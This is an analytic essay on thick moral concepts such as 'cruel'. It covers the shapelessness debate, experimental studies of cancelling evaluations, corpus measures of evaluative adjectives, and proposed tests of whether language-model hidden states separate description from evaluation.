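Roberts thinks this is closer to what McDowell originally meant. McDowell was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie, who in his view treated values as something people project onto a world that contains none. He was discussing evaluative concepts in general, including thin ones, which have no descriptive part to remove. He accepted that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, meaning that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other way. But it doesn't follow that cruel acts form a recognisable group in non-evaluative terms. Each could be cruel because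 of its non-evaluative features, even if those features vary from one act to the next without a pattern.

McDowell didn't claim to have proved this. He wanted to remove what he saw as a prejudice against it, and Roberts says there is no conclusive argument on either side. Shapelessness is supported by its explanation of why outsiders, who don't share the evaluation, fail to apply the concept correctly, but both the outsiders and their failure are imaginary.

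Separabilists can accept shapelessness too, so inseparabilists need to claim more. Roberts argues that they must deny that the evaluation in a thick concept is thin, and must also hold that no particular non-evaluative feature has to be present in every case where the concept applies. Someone can show tact, for example, by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, by staying and drawing attention to herself, or even by rudely interrupting a friend who is about to make a blunder. Inseparabilists must also be holists, who think that a feature that makes one act tactful can make another tactless, and particularists, who think there are no true and useful general principles about what an act must be like to be tactful.

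Roberts accepts a consequence that many philosophers would resist. Two acts could share all their own non-evaluative features, and one could be tactful and the other not, because their surroundings differ. Being exactly alike in non-evaluative respects guarantees being alike in value only for whole possible worlds. Dependence on surroundings sounds reasonable for tact, since whether a remark is tactful depends on who else is in the room. But if anything in the surroundings might matter, it is hard to see how anybody learns the word.

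### Why a finite learner seems to need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith press this point in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They note that descriptive information plays a major role in our moral judgments. Suppose we learn that somebody broke a promise, and judge that she did wrong. We then hear that she had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first judgment.

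The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument step by step. Worlds that are alike in their natural features are alike morally. So for each complete way the natural facts could be, N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on, there is a true statement that anything of that kind has a certain moral property. If we take all the ways that go with being right, and let N stand for "N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …", we get one long statement:

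(x)(Nx → Mx)

Anything that is N is right. A particularist can accept this, because N might be an endless jumble. But people learn "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, and they couldn't do so if the cases had nothing in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that N has a pattern, which learners pick up.

A child hears *cruel* used of teasing a cat, mocking a classmate's stammer and a few dozen other things. Some years later, she correctly applies it to a character in a novel without help. If these cases share no non-evaluative pattern, her success seems inexplicable.

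The pattern needn't be simple. Wittgenstein thought that games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games then share the disjunctive feature of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃, where these are the overlapping similarities.

*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) defends particularists with several replies, including one from Jay Garfield. If the pattern is too complicated to state, we need an explanation of how limited creatures learn it, and if it is short and clear, it is odd that nobody has managed to state it. This reply is not very convincing, because most people can recognise a friend's face or an ungrammatical sentence without being able to say how, even though there is a pattern.

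Dancy gives a second reply in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), where he denies that learning from instances requires a kind of similarity that only a believer in principles can accept. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes. On this theory, people learn "bird" by picking up features typical of birds, such as flying and having feathers, though not every bird has all of them. Tsu adds that people take longer to classify penguins as birds than robins, as we would expect if they were comparing them with a typical bird. Tsu also cites John Horty's work on default reasoning, according to which we learn that birds fly and learn when to set this default aside.

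Both proposals explain how someone can learn a word without finding a feature common to everything it applies to. It is less clear that they support shapelessness. "Has enough of the typical features" is itself a pattern, and if those features are non-evaluative, an outsider could learn to use it. Defaults raise a similar question. By default, causing pain is cruel, but not when it is part of medical treatment, unless the treatment is a pretext, and so on. If a learner could state all the exceptions non-evaluatively, she wouldn't need to understand the evaluation to apply the word.

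Tsu takes a different kind of reply from McDowell. Learners may apply a concept to new cases in the same way because the learners are alike, not because the cases are. They share interests, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner could watch the dance several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still not see why it is called piety.

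This explains how the child gets from the cat to the novel, since she reacts to both as others in her community do. An opponent might answer that the acts then do have something in common, because they would all outrage people like her. A scientist with a good enough theory of those people could predict what they would call cruel. But the scientist would be relying on their evaluations at second hand, as the historian does, and McDowell needn't deny that she could succeed.

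Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that we apply words because of how things are, so if right actions had no pattern at the natural level, it would be incredible that we use "right" consistently. Tsu answers that people consistently call two very different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade". He adds that whether two things count as similar depends on the standard of similarity, which his opponents haven't supplied. The jade example gives limited support, because anyone can memorise a list of two minerals. Shapelessness would be more like a word that kept applying to new minerals.

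### Shapeless words that don't evaluate

Väyrynen thinks that this has little to do with evaluation in particular. His example is *painful*, which isn't an evaluative word. It is hard to see how someone who didn't understand the word could work out which experiences are painful from a description that left pain out. Philosophers have had notorious trouble analysing even *horse* and *red*. In biology, an anatomical structure can keep its role in development when the genes or cells that produce it change, so words for such structures may not match any lower-level pattern either.

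According to Väyrynen, the examples show at most that we can't say which acts are cruel without relying on *cruel* itself. The outsider may fail for that reason rather than because she lacks the disapproval. If so, her failure doesn't show that *cruel* is evaluative in meaning, let alone that its evaluation is inseparable from its description. Väyrynen allows that McDowell might welcome the comparison, since McDowell says much the same about continuing a series of numbers. Most people who appeal to shapelessness wouldn't want to go that far.

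Some apparent shapelessness also comes from context. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee. Someone who pooled everything people call old would find no pattern, although there is a simple one for trees and another for bees. Väyrynen thinks *selfish* may work the same way. Suppose a selfish person is one who prefers her own happiness to a sufficiently greater gain for others. Once the context settles how much greater the gain must be, anyone who meets that threshold is selfish, and one can apply it without thinking about selfishness.

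Whether an act is *cruel* depends on several factors, including how much someone suffers, why, and what the agent cared about. Väyrynen suggests that even words like this may have a pattern once the context fixes how much each factor counts. An inseparabilist could reply that people decide how much each factor counts by evaluating. Whether a teacher's sarcasm is harsh enough to be cruel seems to depend on how much a pupil should have to put up with, and an outsider would have no way to settle that.

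### Early networks

Before language models, philosophers used neural networks as examples of learning without principles. Dancy suggested that they might show how someone could learn the difference between right and wrong without moral rules. A network does follow rules, such as the equation that sets the activity of each unit, but these aren't about morality.

Paul Churchland proposes more broadly in *Rules* that moral knowledge consists of learned patterns in a brain or an artificial network. He claims that animals show moral perception, moral reasoning and even retribution without a language in which to state a rule, and he also mentions people with global aphasia after a stroke. On his account, training divides up a space of possible internal states so that cases the network treats alike lie close together. Researchers now describe the hidden states of language models in the same way,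 as positions in a space.

In a 2012 paper, Guarini applied these ideas in a network called the Moral Case Classifier. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network received a case one phrase at a time, each encoded as a short list of numbers, through 8 input units that fed 24 hidden units. After each phrase, the network copied the hidden values to 24 context units, which passed them back when the next phrase arrived and so served as a working memory. A single output unit gave the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

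Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Training went much better when the network had to classify each case as it unfolded, and some networks could learn no other way. The network classified killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases. It classified allowing another to die for the same reason as permissible, again in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases. These classifications concern permissibility, which is a thin moral concept, rather than a thick one like *cruel*.

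Guarini then examined the hidden units. Although the network had received no information about which cases were similar, permissible and impermissible cases lay on different sides of the space of hidden-unit activations. One case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible group, but the network still classified it as impermissible. Guarini also tested fragments. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" on its own as impermissible. When a blank replaced the verb, and the only other information was that Jill gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

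Guarini concluded that killing counted against an act and escaping a burden counted in its favour. The burden counted more in the hidden layer, and the killing counted more in the output. He calls such regularities contributory standards. A feature always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary with the rest of the case. This is a problem for Dancy, who rejects even these modest principles. Guarini argues that if killing to escape a burden had worked as an indivisible whole, it would be a mystery why the case lay where it did.

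The result shows that a network can use something like a principle without anyone having stated it, but it is weak evidence about shapelessness. The researcher chose the labels, which followed a pattern simple enough for a few dozen units to learn. He also chose the features. Phrases about an imposed burden or the suffering of many innocents already pick out what matters morally, which McDowell's outsider doesn't know how to do.

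### Is a language model an outsider?

Language models face far fewer restrictions. They take in ordinary text and apply "cruel" to situations nobody has described before, usually much as a careful speaker would. One could argue that the outsider can therefore succeed, because a language model only performs arithmetic on vectors and disapproves of nothing, yet has learned which acts are cruel.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the model learned from people who write about how they feel about cruelty as well as about cruelty itself. The word appears in angry letters, in novels where the cruel character comes to a bad end, and in court reports where a judge explains a sentence. Even where the word is missing, the text records who apologised and who stopped speaking to whom. Encoding the insiders' evaluations would help a model predict such text, whether or not the model has any of its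 own. It is therefore more like the historian than the outsider, and McDowell never claimed that the historian would fail.

The numbers that make up a model's weights, together with the rules of its arithmetic, specify exactly which sentences it will link to "cruel". In one sense this is a non-evaluative pattern, but it holds among sentences, and the people who wrote them had already done much of the sorting. A narrator who mentions that the boy laughed while the dog whimpered has selected the details that matter. McDowell and Roberts also deny only a similarity that a person could grasp without the evaluative concept, and a formula with billions of terms is not that. Their thesis is therefore compatible with a machine that gets every case right, which makes it less exciting than it first sounded.

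Success on new cases can also be shallower than it appears. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* examined classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a dataset that tests moral judgment in general rather than thick concepts. Their accuracy on the original material was 99.8%. It fell to as low as 51%, close to chance if the two answers are equally common, when changes of as few as three to five words altered which answer was right. Adding wording that implied a situation already fitted one label reduced it to 77%. The classifiers were evidently relying partly on the stories' wording, including hints of evaluation. Today's language models are far more capable, but the same question arises about any model that learned from people's comments on what happened.

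### A fairer test

To make a language model an outsider, researchers would have to train it from the start on text without the insiders' evaluations. Besides *cruel* and its synonyms, they would need to remove *good*, *bad* and all the thick words, along with praise, blame, apologies and punishments, and preferably stories in which kind people prosper and wicked people suffer. The remaining text might be instrument readings, manuals, and plain records of what people did and the bodily effects.

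Researchers could then show the model several hundred acts that ordinary speakers had sorted into cruel and not cruel, using an invented word such as "dax" in place of "cruel". They would test whether the model applied "dax" correctly to new acts, including hard ones, such as the forgotten party invitation and the spinal tap, and pairs that differ by a few words but call for different answers. A second model would get the same examples after training on ordinary text, randomly cut to the same length as the first model's training text.

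Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as evaluative, and they may not. Roberts thinks that for an inseparabilist even "suffering" is evaluative. If the researchers leave the word in the training data and the model succeeds, she can say that the data already contained the evaluation. If they take it out and the model fails, Burton can say that they removed the description. The best they could do is train several models, adding the disputed material in stages, and see at which stage "dax" becomes learnable. They could add injuries first, then reports of pain and of what people wanted, then words like "harm" and "suffering", then other people's reactions.

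Given Väyrynen's point about *painful*, the researchers should also remove all talk of pain from a model's training text and test whether the model can learn a substitute for "painful" from examples. If it does no better than the outsider does with "dax", the missing evaluation may not be why the outsider fails.

If a model trained on the strictest text applied *cruel* correctly, that would be strong evidence that the word has a non-evaluative pattern, at least across the cases tested, and hence against shapelessness. The model might still have worked out for itself something like the idea that injuries are bad for those who suffer them, and researchers would need to examine its hidden states to find out. Failure would be harder to interpret, since poor training could cause it. Even if the comparison models did well, failure would mainly count against Hare, because Burton also expects the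 outsider to fail.

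## Do speakers treat the evaluation as part of the meaning?

Researchers can ask ordinary speakers whether a person can call an act cruel and then take back the negative evaluation. Kyle, like Elstein and Hurka, thinks the evaluation is part of what "cruel" means. If so, a speaker who takes it back contradicts herself. If she only conveys the evaluation by using the word, she should be able to withdraw it without contradiction. Philosophers mostly relied on their own intuitions about such sentences until two philosophers at the University of Zurich began asking hundreds of people.

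### Taking the verdict back

The method comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker gets across by saying it. "There is the door" can be used to ask someone to leave. Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature, and a speaker can cancel it by adding that she isn't asking anyone to go. She can't cancel something her words entail. "Tom is a bachelor, but by that I am not saying he is unmarried" is a contradiction, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

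The cancellability test for thick words uses sentences such as "What Tom did was rude, but by that I am not saying something negative". If the evaluation is part of the meaning of "rude", people should find this sentence about as contradictory as the one about the bachelor. If the evaluation is a conversational implicature, they should find it about as acceptable as the one about the door.

The test can't decide every dispute about thick concepts. Inseparabilists also think that "rude" evaluates in virtue of its meaning, so a high contradiction rating fits their view as well as it fits Elstein and Hurka's. A high rating doesn't refute every pragmatic account either, since information that speakers take for granted can be as hard to cancel as an entailment, and Väyrynen thinks the evaluation is roughly this kind of information.

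In the first experiment of *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter (2020) recruited 205 people online. Each read four sentences in which a speaker says something and then cancels part of what it conveys. Depending on the group, the speaker cancelled an implicature, an entailment, or the evaluation in a positive or a negative thick word. Participants rated whether she contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The average was 3.74 for implicatures, 7.17 for entailments and 6.49 for thick words. The difference between thick words and entailments narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .062), and the researchers warned that a larger sample might have made it significant.

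*Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021) recruited 868 people and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round on what a contradiction is. The study tested six negative words (*cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish, vicious*) and six positive ones (*compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest, virtuous*), and applied them to both people's actions and their character. It also added a second kind of implicature, which depends less on context. For example, "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests in almost any conversation that she left a few.

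| What Sally takes back | Mean rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Implicature that depends on the occasion ("There is the door") | 2.70 |
| Implicature that holds generally ("some of the cookies") | 3.04 |
| Evaluation in a positive thick word, of behaviour | 5.98 |
| Evaluation in a positive thick word, of character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a negative thick word, of character | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a negative thick word, of behaviour | 7.29 |
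| Entailment ("This is a couch", so it is furniture) | 7.33 |

As a group, the thick words differed significantly from both the entailments and the implicatures, so neither prediction was exactly right. But they scored only about 0.6 or 0.7 points below the entailments and more than 3.5 points above the implicatures, and the negative words alone did not differ significantly from the entailments. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favour the semantic view.

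When Sally called someone's behaviour cruel but denied saying anything negative about it, participants gave this an average contradiction rating of 8.05, the highest for any thick word. They even found it more contradictory than calling something a lake but denying that one is saying it consists of water, which averaged 6.10.

That figure is less decisive against Väyrynen than it looks, because he allows the description in *cruel* to include the word "evil". Anyone who says that Tom inflicted an evil and didn't care is already saying something negative about what he did, so Väyrynen could expect people to hear a contradiction. To test his view on *cruel*, Sally would have to cancel only the overall verdict, by saying that what Tom did was cruel but that she doesn't mean it was bad of him.

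### Why praise is easier to cancel

In both experiments, people found it easier to cancel the evaluation in a positive word than in a negative one, which the researchers call the polarity effect. In the 2021 study, the gap was 1.31 points for behaviour and 0.99 for character, and every negative word scored higher than its positive partner. *Honest* had the lowest rating of all the thick words, 5.12 when Sally applied it to behaviour. No philosophical account had predicted this effect, since philosophers tend to discuss *cruel* and *generous* as if what is true of one must be true of the other.

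Willemsen and Reuter first considered whether their negative words simply expressed stronger evaluations. They asked 399 people how good or bad each kind of behaviour is, and how positive or negative it is to ascribe it to somebody. The positive words got stronger ratings on both questions.

A second possible explanation was that people can easily think of cases where a good trait goes wrong. Someone can be too honest, or courageous in a bad cause, whereas it is hard to imagine an act that is good because it is cruel. To make such cases less likely to come to mind, the researchers had 212 people rate how natural it sounds to call an act "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad". The sentences with positive words were still rated more natural, at 3.81 against 2.71, and the researchers took this as evidence against the explanation. But "courageous, but good" makes sense only to someone who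 thinks courage might not be good, so the sentence may well have prompted the cases it was meant to keep out.

The 2021 paper treats this explanation more favorably and calls it powerful. Participants took slightly longer over sentences with positive words, as they would if they were searching for exceptions. But the effect also appeared for traits, and although it is easy to think of an honest remark that someone should have kept to herself, it is harder to think of a reason why honesty is not a good trait to have.

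The third explanation is that people may hold speakers to negative words more strictly because those words can damage someone's reputation, which is a matter of manners rather than meaning. The researchers asked 190 people whether Sally should have avoided the word if she didn't mean the evaluation. Agreement averaged 6.9 for negative words and 5.8 for positive ones. If participants were partly expressing disapproval of Sally when they said that she contradicted herself, the contradiction ratings for negative words are too high, and those for positive words better reflect how the evaluation attaches to the word. That could help the pragmatic view, but even the positive words had contradiction ratings about twice as high as the implicatures.

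Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the same effect when they varied the sentences, for example by making them about people in general. They also found it for the thin words "good" and "bad". This was surprising, because saying that what Tom did was good seems to be just saying something positive about it.

A later paper, *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (2024), explains the effect by what people expect of one another. If a cashier gives the right change, we may call him honest without praising him, since he has only done what we expect. Willemsen and colleagues call this the deflated use of a positive word. Negative words have no such use because nobody is expected to be, for example, cruel. In one of their experiments, participants took a positive thick word to carry little or no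 praise when the person it described merely met expectations, and a great deal when she exceeded them.

The result for thin words gives some empirical support to Eklund's worry that reasoning like Väyrynen's would also take the evaluation out of the meaning of *good*. If the relatively low rating for *honest* showed that its evaluation lies partly outside its meaning, the same would be true of *good*. Explaining the rating by a deflated use avoids this difficulty, because a word can have praise as part of its ordinary meaning and still have a second, weaker use.

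### Verdicts and reasons

Williams and Dancy tie thick concepts to reasons for acting, and separate experiments test that connection. In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, Willemsen and Martens described a woman weighing several options who notes that one of them "would be cruel", or generous, or uncommon. Four hundred people judged how far this would count for or against the option in her eyes, on a scale from −4 to 4. Negative thick words averaged −2.43 and positive ones 2.39, close to the figures for thin words. Descriptive words such as "ordinary" and "pragmatic" averaged 1.11, so they weren't entirely neutral.

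The researchers then had a speaker call an act cruel, for example, and add that she isn't saying the person should have acted differently. People accepted this fairly readily, and Willemsen and Martens conclude that evaluative words most likely convey reasons by conversational implicature. But the speaker withdraws only the claim that the person should have acted differently, all things considered. A reason can count against an act and still be outweighed. Dancy, who thinks rudeness is sometimes just what a situation calls for, would expect people to accept the sentence. To threaten the connection between cruelty and reasons, the speaker would have to deny that the cruelty counted against the act at all.

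### Counting "truly" and "really"

Researchers can also study evaluation by looking at how people ordinarily use words, instead of asking them about contradictions. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, observe that "truly honest" sounds natural and "truly sunny" rather odd. They suggest that "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective, so they expect people to use these words more with evaluative adjectives than with others.

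They chose 45 adjectives, of which 6 were thin, 20 thick and 9 descriptive, such as *narrow* and *wooden*. The remaining 10 were what they call value-associated. Words like *sunny* and *homeless* call up something pleasant or unpleasant, but a speaker who uses them doesn't normally approve or disapprove of anything. Then, in a large collection of American English, they counted how often each adjective follows "truly" and "really":

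eval(x) = ½ × (truly-rate of x / average truly-rate + really-rate of x / average really-rate)

An adjective's truly-rate is the share of its uses that follow "truly". *Cruel* follows "truly" 0.40 times and "really" 3.57 times per thousand uses, compared with averages of about 0.84 and 5.60 for all 45 adjectives. Its rates are therefore about 0.48 and 0.64 of the averages, and its score is the mean of these two ratios, 0.56. An adjective with average rates would score 1.

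Thin words averaged 2.31, non-moral thick words such as *delicious* and *stupid* 1.75, and moral thick words 0.99. Value-associated and descriptive words averaged only 0.25 and 0.22. The word "very" showed no such pattern, so the method isn't just finding adjectives that people like to intensify. After excluding two words with extreme scores, *awful* and *disgusting*, the researchers fitted a model that predicts from the score alone whether an adjective is evaluative. It classified 39 of 43 adjectives correctly (90.7%), compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common class.

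*Cruel* was one of the four mistakes, along with *friendly*, *rich* and *loud*. The model also gives *lewd* only an 8% chance of being evaluative. *Awful* is at least as strong as *cruel* and has the highest score of all, so being too strong to need "truly" probably doesn't explain the mistake on *cruel*.

Nine moral words occur in both the corpus study and the 2021 experiment, so the two measures can be compared. The table shows the ratings for behaviour.

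| Word | Contradiction rating when Sally cancels the evaluation | Eval score |
|---|---|---|
| cruel | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| vicious | 7.85 | 0.92 |
| rude | 7.65 | 0.78 |
| selfish | 6.80 | 0.97 |
| compassionate | 6.60 | 1.84 |
| friendly | 6.44 | 0.49 |
| generous | 6.23 | 0.63 |
| courageous | 5.38 | 2.02 |
| honest | 5.12 | 1.14 |

If anything, words that score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other. Nine words are too few to establish much, but the comparison suggests that how often people stress an evaluation is distinct from how firmly it belongs to the word. Reuter and colleagues tentatively offer their score as a measure of evaluative intensity. It seems better at telling evaluative adjectives from others than at ranking the evaluative ones.

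### Is the evaluation just valence?

Pleasantness or unpleasantness alone does not distinguish evaluative words from other words, so it may not explain why thick words behave as they do. Linguists have long lists that score each word's sentiment from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). Reuter and colleagues point out that in one of these lists *sunny* and *honest* both score +0.76, while *moldy* and *rude* both score −0.71.

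Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, tried using the sentiment of neighbouring words instead. People tend to join similar adjectives, as in "generous and friendly", so an adjective's neighbours might show whether it is evaluative. He collected 22,500 Reddit comments in which "and" joins one of the 45 listed adjectives to another adjective, and scored the sentiment of the other adjective. His better classifier, which also considered whether the adjective described something living, distinguished evaluative from non-evaluative words with 62% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common class.

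Valence does matter to how people treat thick words, though. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), from Tilburg University, combined the cancellability test with a cloze task, in which people fill a gap in a sentence. Both the valence of the words and the words they appear with in large collections of text reliably predicted the results. The paper attributes this to automatic positive and negative associations, which people presumably learn by repeatedly encountering the same words together. The evaluation in *cruel* might therefore be nothing more than the unpleasantness the word has acquired.

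A larger study, *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), tests that idea by comparing thick words with descriptive words of similar valence in English, Dutch and Italian. It uses the same two tasks and adds data on free association, where people give the words that a prompt brings to mind. Thick and descriptive words behaved differently even after careful matching. Matteo Colombo and Giovanni Cassani reported the same conclusion from data in these three languages in a 2024 talk, whose abstract is on The Experimental Philosophy Blog.

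The two Tilburg results are compatible. Valence can help to predict which thick words people find hardest to cancel without explaining why thick words as a group differ from words like *sunny*. But if evaluation were the same thing as valence, *honest* and *sunny* should behave alike, and the 2026 study is evidence against this. Similarly, a direction for valence in a language model might not distinguish *rude* from *moldy*, and something else in the model would then have to account for the difference in how people use them.

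The 2026 study also found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words, which conflicts with the polarity effect. The effect may be limited to moral words or to English. The Zurich experiments on cancelling were in English and all their thick words were moral, while the Tilburg study also included epistemic words such as *smart* and aesthetic ones. But the Tilburg study found no reliable difference between moral, epistemic and aesthetic words, which makes a limit to moral words less likely. Until someone runs the same sentences in several languages, it would be unwise to fault a language model for treating *honest* and *cruel* alike.

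Matching for valence also does not show that approval or disapproval is what makes thick words different. People argue more often about whether a remark was rude than about whether a day is sunny, and that alone may make thick words behave differently in all these tasks. An experimenter could check by adding descriptive words that people dispute just as often, such as *bald* or *tall*, and seeing whether the difference remains.

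## What would a separable thick concept look like in a network?

Contradiction ratings record how people react to a sentence. To look for separability inside a network, researchers need a claim about its hidden states that could turn out to be false. Suppose they run many sentences containing "thrifty" through a model, average the hidden states for that word at one layer, and call the result h(thrifty). They do the same for "stingy", "cruel" and other thick words. If the network stores the description and the evaluation as distinct components, each average should be roughly a sum:

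h(c) = d(c) + e(c)·v + r(c)

Here d(c) is a vector for the description in the concept c, and v is a direction for evaluation that all the concepts share. The number e(c) gives the sign and strength of the evaluation, and r(c) is the remainder.

The equation alone rules out nothing, since anyone can make it true by counting the whole hidden state as description. It is a substantive claim only if something other than h(c) fixes the description, for instance if two words share a description. Then v must be the same for every concept and the leftover must be small. In an entangled network, the leftover is large or the vector from a bad concept to its good counterpart varies across concepts.

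### Four words in two dimensions

Imagine two networks whose hidden states each have only two numbers. Assume for now that "thrifty" and "stingy" share a description, roughly holding on to money, and that "courageous" and "reckless" share another, taking risks.

| | Separable network | Entangled network |
|---|---|---|
| thrifty | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| stingy | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |
| courageous | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
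| reckless | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| thrifty minus stingy | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| courageous minus reckless | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

The separable network fits the equation exactly. The description is (4, 0) for the money words and (1, 0) for the risk words, v is (0, 1), and e is 1 or −1. Adding (0, 2) to "reckless" gives (1, 1), which is "courageous".

In the entangled network the two differences are orthogonal (at right angles). Adding (0, 2) to "reckless" gives (0, 3), which doesn't match any of the words. But a probe can still separate good from bad by adding the first number to three times the second. This gives "thrifty" a score of 7, "courageous" 5, "reckless" 3 and "stingy" 1, so a threshold of 4 classifies all four correctly.

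An accurate linear probe doesn't show that evaluation is separable from description. The probe needs only a boundary with the good words on one side and the bad words on the other, and each good word can differ from its bad counterpart in a different way. Such a boundary is even easier to find in real hidden states, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a linear probe can separate a few hundred points under almost any labeling.

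A better check is to train the probe on one pair and test it on another. A probe trained only on "thrifty" and "stingy" would rely on the second number. It would also sort "courageous" from "reckless" in the separable network, but not in the entangled network, where the second number is 1 for both. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses this kind of transfer, which neuroscientists call cross-condition generalization. In the study, models played a game in which an unannounced switch reversed the correct responses to four nonsense words, so a player who understood the game could reverse every answer after one mistake. Training the higher layers towards a geometry that supports transfer made sessions with this kind of inference 2.7 times as common. The game did not involve evaluation, but the result suggests that a geometry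 that lets a probe transfer, rather than only fit, can affect what a model does.

### A shared difference vector

The most direct test of the equation is to subtract one member of each matched pair from the other, over many pairs, and see whether the differences point the same way. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation, such as male and female in "king" and "queen". A concept has a linear representation if every such difference is a positive multiple of a single vector, so the differences may vary in length, as e(c) may vary in the equation.

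"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" examined 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, such as verb form, capitalization and the language of a word, using the vectors the model holds for the words it can output. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words that vary in the concept lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. None of the 27 was a thick concept.

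Real differences are never exactly parallel, so researchers also use a parallelism score, the average cosine between the difference vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) shows that a score of 1 implies the condition that Park and colleagues set. The separable network above scores 1, and the entangled one scores 0.

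A shared vector that passes this test could still represent only valence, not evaluation. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to compute a vector from descriptive words of matched valence and check whether the thick pairs share anything beyond it.

### Why an angle depends on a choice

A cosine depends on an inner product, the rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. Park and colleagues point out that training doesn't determine one. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final hidden state by that word's vector, entry by entry, and adding the products. Anyone could transform all the word vectors with an invertible matrix and apply a compensating matrix to the hidden states without changing any score or prediction.

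In the entangled network, replacing each position (x, y) with (x + y, y) turns the differences (0, 2) and (2, 0) into (2, 2) and (2, 0), which raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.71. The probe's weights have to change from (1, 3) to (1, 2) to keep the four words' scores at 7, 1, 5 and 3. In the separable network, both differences become (2, 2), so they remain parallel. A change of coordinates can therefore alter the angle between two difference vectors, but not whether they are parallel.

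Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that a cosine requires an inner product, while a difference vector does not. They add that a probe and a difference vector change in different ways when the coordinates change, so a cosine between the two compares different kinds of object. Some parts of a network allow more freedom to change coordinates than others. At the queries and keys, the vectors that attention heads compare, the weights can absorb such a change without altering what the model computes, so angles there carry no information about the model itself. That change does not affect the residual stream, so angles between hidden states may be meaningful, but a researcher has to defend the choice of inner product.

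Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes "causally separable" concepts, those that can vary freely, orthogonal. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. They estimate the inner product from the spread of the model's word vectors, assuming that the values of two such concepts are almost independent for a random word. This is reasonable for gender and language, but philosophers dispute whether description and evaluation can vary freely in thick concepts. A researcher who assumes they can when choosing the inner product can't cite the resulting right angle as evidence that they are separable.

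Orthogonal directions are weak evidence that two properties are separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Two properties can also have non-orthogonal directions without being entangled. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy". If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71, but a probe with weights (1, −1) responds only to "cat" and one with weights (0, 1) responds only to "happy".

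### Statistical independence

Another test ignores pairs and looks at how hidden states are distributed across many texts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ask when a feature that occupies several dimensions is really a combination of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

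1. The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
2. The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions.

They give latitude and longitude as an example of independence, and the breed of a dog as an example of a mixture. A feature that is neither independent nor a mixture is irreducible. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and no rotation changes that. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles to calculate with days and months. Language models therefore do contain irreducible features, although these ones don't involve evaluation.

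Of independence and mixture, only independence bears on thick concepts. A network could have one direction for *cruel* and another for *gaudy* that are never active together. The pair would count as a mixture, but neither concept would be split into a description and an evaluation.

To allow for imperfect cases, Engels and colleagues measure how much information one part gives about the other, using the rotation that minimises it. Zero means that the parts are independent. If the four words are equally common, the separable network scores 0 bits and the entangled one about 0.31. If "stingy" and "courageous" are instead each four times as common as "thrifty" and "reckless", the separable network scores about 0.28 bits, almost as high as the entangled one's earlier score, though its vectors are unchanged. The score therefore depends on how often people combine a description with an evaluation,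 as well as on how the network stores them. People rarely praise anyone for inflicting pain out of indifference, so a network could store the two parts of *cruel* separately and still fail the test.

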